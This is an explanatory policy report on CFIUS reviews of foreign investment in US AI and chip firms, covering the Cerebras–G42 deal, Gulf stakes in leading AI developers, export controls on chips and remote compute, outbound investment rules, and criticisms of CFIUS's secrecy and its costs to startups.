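The withdrawal also does not show that CFIUS accepted the argument about jurisdiction. If it had, the changes to the commercial contract would be hard to explain, because prices and order volumes do not affect whether shares carry votes. CFIUS may have been concerned that G42 could influence Cerebras through its orders. A company that earns more than 80 percent of its revenue from one customer has a strong incentive to do what that customer wants. The committee has not published its reasons, so this is a guess.

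The purchase never took place. Either company could end the agreement if the deal had not closed by April 15, 2025, less than three weeks after the withdrawal. After that date, Cerebras removed G42 from the share agreement, which ended the option. The companies also terminated the commercial contract.

It is unclear how much CFIUS had to do with this outcome. Cerebras had a financial reason to let the deadline pass, because its shares had become worth much more than the agreed $14.66. The company valued them at $27.02 in September 2024 and sold new ones for about $36 a year later. When its obligation to sell shares to G42 at the agreed price ended, it recorded a gain of $363.3 million, without which it would have made a loss in 2025. But if the review had been quicker, the sale might have closed before the shares rose so far above that price.

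The review also delayed Cerebras's stock market listing. The company filed to go public in September 2024 and withdrew the filing in October 2025, days after raising $1.1 billion privately, according to SiliconANGLE's *Wafer-scale chip startup Cerebras withdraws IPO filing after $1.1B round* (2025). Cerebras (2026) announced a new filing on April 17, 2026, and the next month offered 30 million shares to the public at $185 each. At that price, the shares G42 had planned to buy for $335 million would have been worth about $4.2 billion.

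G42 did obtain some shares before the listing. In December 2025, Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* reported that Cerebras no longer named G42 as an investor. However, Cerebras gave G42 a warrant (a right to buy shares at a fixed price) that same month and a second one in April 2026. G42 used both to buy about 3.5 million non-voting shares at one cent each. The shares were worth about $650 million at the offering price but made up less than 2 percent of the company.

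These shares can be converted into ordinary shares with one vote each. Even after conversion, G42 would have less than 0.1 percent of the votes, because the founders and other early shareholders hold stock with 20 votes a share. The warrants are therefore unlikely to give G42 control. Whether they are covered investments depends on any other rights G42 received with them.

Cerebras also remained dependent on Abu Dhabi for its sales. G42's share of revenue fell from 85 percent in 2024 to 24 percent in 2025, but the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which is in Abu Dhabi and which Cerebras treats as a party related to G42, provided another 62 percent in 2025. If CFIUS was worried about customer influence, the end of the share purchase did little to reduce that influence. The two customers' combined share, 86 percent in 2025, should fall as Cerebras delivers computing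 power to OpenAI under a contract worth more than $20 billion.

### Stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

Gulf investors have also invested in the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund that G42 and Mubadala launched in 2024, owns stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). QIA has invested in Anthropic and xAI. Humain, an AI company backed by Saudi Arabia's PIF, has invested in xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

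Sheikh Tahnoon chairs MGX, so it has the same overlap between security policy and investment that worried officials in 2023. Anthropic at first refused Gulf money on national security and moral grounds but later changed its position. In 2026, MGX took part in the $65 billion funding round that valued Anthropic at $965 billion.

Semafor did not give the size of these stakes or say whether they came with board seats or access to technical information. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell whether CFIUS had jurisdiction. If CFIUS reviewed any of these investments, the confidentiality rules would normally keep the review secret.

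The mandatory filing rule for foreign governments has a threshold of 25 percent of the votes, so it is unlikely to cover many investments in companies this large. A quarter of Anthropic would have cost about $241 billion at its 2026 valuation. A government-backed fund could spend tens of billions of dollars on Anthropic shares without reaching that threshold, although the technology test might still require it to file.

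Stock market listings may not reveal much more. US companies that go public generally have to name shareholders with more than 5 percent of their voting stock. A $40 billion stake in a company worth $965 billion could fall below that threshold.

### The Known Investor Program

As these investments grew, the Trump administration tried to speed up CFIUS reviews for investors from friendly countries. According to Pillsbury, its February 2025 investment policy called for a fast track open to sovereign wealth funds that avoided partnering with foreign adversaries. Treasury announced the Known Investor Program that May and began a pilot later in the year. CFIUS's annual report describes the pilot but does not name the participants, so it is unclear whether any Gulf fund has joined.

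On February 9, 2026, Treasury asked for public comments on a permanent version of the Known Investor Program. With the request, it published the conditions for joining for the first time, and it accepted comments until March 18, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026). Sidley's *U.S. Treasury Publishes Its Proposal for a “Fast Track” CFIUS Known Investor* (2026) describes the conditions as stringent.

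An investor would have to describe its ownership, governance, operations and compliance systems before filing a specific deal, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *Public Comments Closing Soon on Known Investor Program*. It would also have to disclose its links to adversary countries in detail. Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program* lists the investor's partners in those countries, as well as its companies' operations, its planned investments and its relationships with government or financial institutions there.

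The questionnaire covers much of what CFIUS wanted to know from Gulf funds in 2023, but a fund would now get a benefit in return for answering. Treasury asked for comments on what the benefit should be and suggested shorter reviews or easier discussions before a formal filing, as Hughes Hubbard notes. Treasury also asked whether sovereign wealth funds should have their own version of the questionnaire.

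The program makes the most sense for investors that file often. A fund's owners and Chinese partners are usually the same from one deal to the next, so CFIUS wastes time if it asks about them again each time. If officials already had some of these answers, they could spend more of the review on the American company. Delays can also be expensive for that company, as Cerebras found when the review held up its listing.

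But a fund could take on a Chinese partner after joining the program, so it matters how often members must update their answers. Treasury asked for comments on this as well. Officials would also need a way to check the answers, and a questionnaire can't replace the records that Gulf funds were unwilling to open in 2023. Even if MGX answered completely and honestly, its chairman would still be the UAE's national security adviser.

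CFIUS also learns nothing about the American business from information about the investor, and Treasury has emphasized that it would still examine each deal separately. If it does, the program could save time on routine purchases without weakening reviews of AI companies. But officials may come to treat membership as a sign that an investor is safe, and look less closely at the deals where the investor's access to technology matters most.

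## What can CFIUS not stop, and which other US controls cover it?

CFIUS can act when a foreign investor gains control of an American business, receives certain rights in one, or acquires certain real estate. A foreign government that wants better AI can also buy chips, rent computing power, attract American investors, or hire engineers. Other US laws cover most of these routes, and several of those laws have changed since the start of 2025.

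| Route to AI capability | Main US control | Important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Buying into an American company | CFIUS | Excludes stakes that bring neither control nor special rights |
| Buying advanced chips | Commerce Department export controls | Smuggling |
| Renting computing power abroad | Commerce rule of November 2026 | Applies only above a size threshold |
| Receiving American capital and expertise | Treasury outbound investment rules | Exclude most purchases of listed shares |
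| Building a new site in the United States | Usually none | CFIUS can review only some land deals |
| Hiring engineers | Export controls on sharing technology | Cannot stop people from using their general skills |

A company that fails to get US technology one way can try another. If CFIUS stopped a Chinese AI developer from buying an American chip designer, the developer might still rent the designer's chips from a data center in Malaysia.

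### Buying chips and renting computing power

Companies need a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to export advanced AI chips to China. In guidance from May 2026, BIS (2026) stated that they also need a license if the chips are for a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rule by taking delivery through a foreign subsidiary.

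In January 2026, Commerce eased its policy on chip exports to China and now reviews license applications case by case for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The exporter must certify that supply in the United States is sufficient, and an American third party must test the chips. Commerce still presumes that it will refuse a license if the same chips are shipped to China from another country.

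The United States can sensibly sell China some chips while keeping Chinese investors out of the companies that design them. A buyer can use the chips to train models, but an owner of the company might learn how to make the chips and no longer need to buy any.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could also use chips they could not import by renting them in other countries. BIS (2026) issued an interim rule to close this gap and said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* reported that Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive a week earlier had increased concern about Chinese use of data centers in Southeast Asia.

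The rule took effect on November 19, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. That is roughly 760 H200 chips, which score about 15,800 each. Data centers that share work over a network count as one. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license.

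The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is American. BIS will accept comments until January 19, 2027, and could still change the details.

A Chinese company might stay below the threshold by renting from several unconnected operators, or hide its ownership behind a shell company, so enforcement will matter a great deal. On November 23, Commerce restricted exports to seven Southeast Asian companies, including Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers.

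Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that if the government strictly enforced the rules on renting and smuggling and withdrew the H200 licenses, American computing capacity in 2027 would be 12 times what Chinese firms could use, instead of six times. By 2030 the ratio could be from 5 to 17, depending on how many chips China makes itself. CFIUS can't produce an effect like this because Chinese firms don't need to own any part of an American company to use its chips.

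The November rule also abolished the export classification for AI model weights, the numbers a model learns during training. The Biden administration had created the classification in January 2025 as part of a wider rule, which the Trump administration announced that May it would not enforce. Because CFIUS takes its definition of critical technologies largely from export lists, an AI developer can no longer become a TID U.S. business through that classification.

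### American investment in Chinese AI

The outbound investment rules restrict American investment in certain foreign technology companies, partly because investors bring help as well as money. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Additional Information on Final Regulations Implementing Outbound Investment Executive Order (E.O. 14105)* (2024) lists management advice, access to markets, and introductions to investors and skilled staff as examples of this help. A promising Chinese AI company can probably raise money at home, but it may not find an investor who has already helped build several successful AI companies.

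President Biden ordered the program in August 2023, and Treasury's rule took effect on January 2, 2025. It covers investments in companies from China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Unlike CFIUS, Treasury does not review each deal. The American investor must work out whether the investment is prohibited, requires notice or falls outside the rule. If it requires notice, the investor has 30 days after closing to file.

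An investor who fails to make reasonable inquiries can be liable for facts it should have discovered. When Treasury issued the rule, the maximum civil penalty was the greater of $368,136 or twice the value of the deal. Treasury can also force an investor to sell a prohibited stake.

Congress wrote the program into law in December 2025 through the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. The act names five sectors: semiconductors, AI, quantum technology, supercomputing and hypersonic systems. It also lets Treasury add others, according to *Treasury Proposes Rule to Implement COINS Act Outbound Investment Curbs* (2026). The act extends the program to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, according to the Associated Press report *US Treasury proposes a rule to crack down on high-tech investments* (Wiseman and Tang, 2026).

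On October 22, 2026, Treasury proposed a new rule under the act. The main changes for AI and chips are as follows.

| What the Chinese company does | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Develops an AI system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Develops an AI system trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁵ operations | Usually notice only | Prohibited |
| Develops a smaller AI system with no sensitive use | No restriction | Prohibited |
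| Designs or makes certain advanced chips | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Designs, makes or packages other chips | Notice only | Notice only for most; more types prohibited |

The current rule also prohibits investment in AI systems of any size for certain uses, such as military ones. For systems trained mainly on biological sequence data, the limit is 10²⁴ operations.

Treasury dropped the computing thresholds because AI is advancing too quickly for a single number to identify the most capable models, according to Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls*. A complete ban would also be simpler to follow, since investors would not need to know how much computing power a company had used. But it would cover many products with little military value. For example, an American could not invest $100,000 in a Chinese startup that had trained a small model to translate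 restaurant menus.

In semiconductors, Treasury's proposal would prohibit investment in high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI processors, and in optical components for AI data centers. Some investments would only require notifying Treasury, but even these would be prohibited if the company receiving the money were on the Pentagon's 1260H list of Chinese military companies, according to WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules to Restrict US Investments* (2026).

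Treasury also wants to stop Chinese companies from escaping the program by moving abroad. Its proposal would cover a company if a Chinese person could direct its management or if its main business activities were in China. Rhodium Group links this change to Manus, a Chinese AI startup that moved its legal home to Singapore. Treasury then struggled to justify reviewing an investment in Manus by the American venture firm Benchmark. CFIUS faced a similar problem when Broadcom moved to the United States.

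The proposal is not yet law, so the January 2025 rule still applies. Treasury is taking comments until December 7, 2026, and the act requires a final rule by March 13, 2027. Treasury received about 100 notices of investments in chips and AI in the program's first 21 months, according to its *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026). This number does not show how many prohibited deals investors abandoned or made anyway.

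Even the stricter rule would apply only to investments above $50,000 and would exclude many financial investments, including stock purchases. The current program generally doesn't cover consulting and licensing contracts, and it allows Americans to work for Chinese companies that receive investment. European and Gulf investors can still provide money and advice unless their own governments stop them.

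### New sites and hiring

CFIUS usually cannot review a greenfield investment, such as a foreign company building its own laboratory in the United States, because the company does not buy an American business. The committee can review some purchases of land near military bases, but in 2022 Treasury decided that the committee had no jurisdiction over a Chinese company's purchase near an Air Force base in North Dakota. Treasury has since added bases to the list of those covered, according to the Congressional Research Service.

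CFIUS also cannot review a foreign company's hiring of a US company's staff. If a Chinese AI company opened an office in California and recruited 20 engineers from an American chip designer, it could gain much of what it would have gained by buying the designer, a purchase CFIUS could review. Export controls offer some protection, because sharing controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. They do not stop engineers from using their general skill and experience.

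A foreign government can also steal technology. CFIUS reported that US intelligence agencies consider foreign governments "extremely likely" to use a range of collection methods to obtain critical American technologies. Investment rules can stop a spy from gaining access through ownership, but they do little to prevent hacking.

### The America First Investment Policy

President Trump tried to address some of these gaps in February 2025 with a memorandum, *America First Investment Policy* (2025). It instructs agencies to keep the United States open to foreign investment so that companies develop AI there. It also tells them to use "all necessary legal instruments", including CFIUS, to restrict Chinese-linked investment in American technology. The more clearly other investors could show their independence from China and other adversaries, the fewer restrictions they would face.

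The policy also welcomes passive investment from all foreigners, most of which CFIUS could not review anyway.

The administration has only partly kept its promise of a fast track for allied capital, through the Known Investor pilot. The law firm Covington calls the results mixed, because joining takes a lot of work and the firm has not yet seen faster or more predictable reviews. There has been more progress on outbound investment, with the COINS Act and the proposed rule.

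It is harder to tell whether CFIUS has become stricter with Chinese investors. In 2025, it reviewed eight filings from China that involved critical technology companies, compared with 20 from Japan. These totals include refiled notices and do not show how the cases ended.

The policy promised to end "overly bureaucratic, complex, and open-ended" mitigation agreements for investors from adversary countries, and said that agreements in general should consist of concrete steps with a deadline. Covington calculates that CFIUS adopted mitigation for about 8 percent of notices in 2025, a narrower count than the committee's own 12 percent. The rate was about the same in 2024 and 15 percent in each of the two years before, so most of the decline came before the policy. The Justice Department's figures are better evidence of a change. It required mitigation in 14 percent of the cases it led in fiscal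 year 2025, less than half its average for the previous five years.

The policy's plan to strengthen CFIUS's authority over greenfield investment requires legislation, because a presidential memorandum cannot extend the committee's jurisdiction under Section 721. In a technology strategy released in 2026, the White House said it still intended to pursue this with Congress. The policy also calls for broadening the set of "emerging and foundational" technologies, which the executive branch can largely do itself by adding items to the export control lists.

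### Finding unfiled deals and checking compliance

Even where CFIUS has jurisdiction, it has to find the deals that parties do not file. It uses tips from the public, classified intelligence, news reports, commercial databases and referrals from other agencies. In 2025, it identified thousands of possible non-notified transactions and investigated 90 more closely. Treasury opened official inquiries into 62 and requested filings for nine. In two other cases, the parties filed after CFIUS contacted them but before it formally requested a filing. If parties refuse to file, a member agency can start a review without them.

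The small number of requests might mean that most unfiled deals are harmless or that CFIUS lacks the staff to pursue more, and the figures don't show which. They also leave out the deals CFIUS never found, so they can't be used to calculate what share of evasion it detects. The search did uncover a serious case in HieFo's purchase from EMCORE, but only after the buyer had had access to the technology for some time.

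CFIUS also has to check that companies keep their promises. At the end of 2025, it was monitoring 234 mitigation agreements and sets of conditions. Agencies made 40 site visits that year, where they interviewed staff, inspected records and tested who could enter sensitive areas and computer systems. Even if each visit concerned a different agreement or set of conditions, the visits covered only about 17 percent of the total.

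There had been 79 visits in 2024. Covington thinks the decline probably resulted more from staff losses, other duties and pauses on travel than from enforcement becoming a lower priority. Visits are also an incomplete measure of monitoring because CFIUS can rely on company reports, outside auditors and government-approved security officers. The number of violations would be more useful, but CFIUS did not publish one for mitigation agreements, saying only that many violations do not lead to a penalty. HSF Kramer notes that CFIUS itself warns against drawing trends from its yearly figures.

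### Secrecy and the courts

Critics argue that CFIUS can force a company to give up valuable property without telling it why. The main court case involves Ralls, a company owned by two executives of the Chinese machinery maker Sany. In 2012, Ralls bought four wind farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area. President Obama ordered Ralls to sell them, and Ralls sued.

In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that the government had taken Ralls's property without due process. Before the President decides, a company must receive notice, see the unclassified evidence and have a chance to respond. Treasury's March 2018 letter to Broadcom and Qualcomm explained the government's concerns in this way. But the government does not have to share classified evidence, and Section 721 bars courts from reviewing the President's national security findings, so a company can still lose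 its investment after a fair procedure. Ralls settled with the government in 2015.

Defenders of secrecy usually argue that it protects companies as well as intelligence sources. A firm might not tell CFIUS about weaknesses in its products if competitors could read the filing. Congress provides some oversight, since CFIUS must disclose to it, in a classified report, any recommendation that the President block a deal, and must brief members on request. These reports and briefings can help lawmakers see a pattern of bad decisions, but they are little help to a company that thinks the government has misunderstood its technology.

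### Political bargaining

Another criticism is that presidents can use national security to obtain economic concessions. In January 2025, President Biden blocked Japan's Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel. President Trump reopened the review and allowed the purchase that June under a national security agreement. The agreement gave the government a "golden share", which lets the President veto certain decisions, including moving production abroad or the headquarters out of Pittsburgh. Nippon Steel also promised to invest about $11 billion by 2028.

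Section 721 lists domestic production for national defense among the factors CFIUS considers, which supports a veto over moving steel production abroad. The national security case for requiring the headquarters to stay in Pittsburgh seems much weaker.

The case could matter for chip companies because some are the only suppliers of a military component. Covington reports that agencies now disagree about whether foreigners should be able to buy these suppliers at all, even with supply guarantees. It also reports that talks over conditions can turn into a wider debate about whether a deal serves "America First" interests. Buyers who expect that debate may offer factories or jobs to win approval, even when these don't reduce the security risk.

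### The cost to startups

CFIUS reviews can also make it harder for young companies to raise money. A startup with six months of cash may not survive a long review, and an American investor who can close quickly could demand a lower price. The short declaration was meant to help, but it has become less predictable. CFIUS cleared about 66 percent of declarations in 2025, down from 78 percent in 2024, and requested a full notice for 26 percent, up from 15 percent.

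Startups can avoid most CFIUS reviews by accepting passive foreign money. This is reasonable for a company that already has a strong American lead investor, but less useful for one whose only willing lead investor is foreign and wants a board seat. The largest AI developers have raised tens of billions of dollars with Gulf participation, but that is little evidence that a small chip designer with no revenue could raise money as easily.

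CFIUS statistics don't show how much foreign investment CFIUS deters, because they omit investors who never made an offer. Comparing funding before and after FIRRMA would also be misleading, since China began limiting its own companies' foreign investments before the law passed. A better test would measure whether foreign funding fell more after 2018 for startups that make critical technologies than for otherwise similar startups. It would also need to check whether American investors replaced the missing money, because a startup that loses a foreign investor but raises the same amount at home has lost much less than one that closes.
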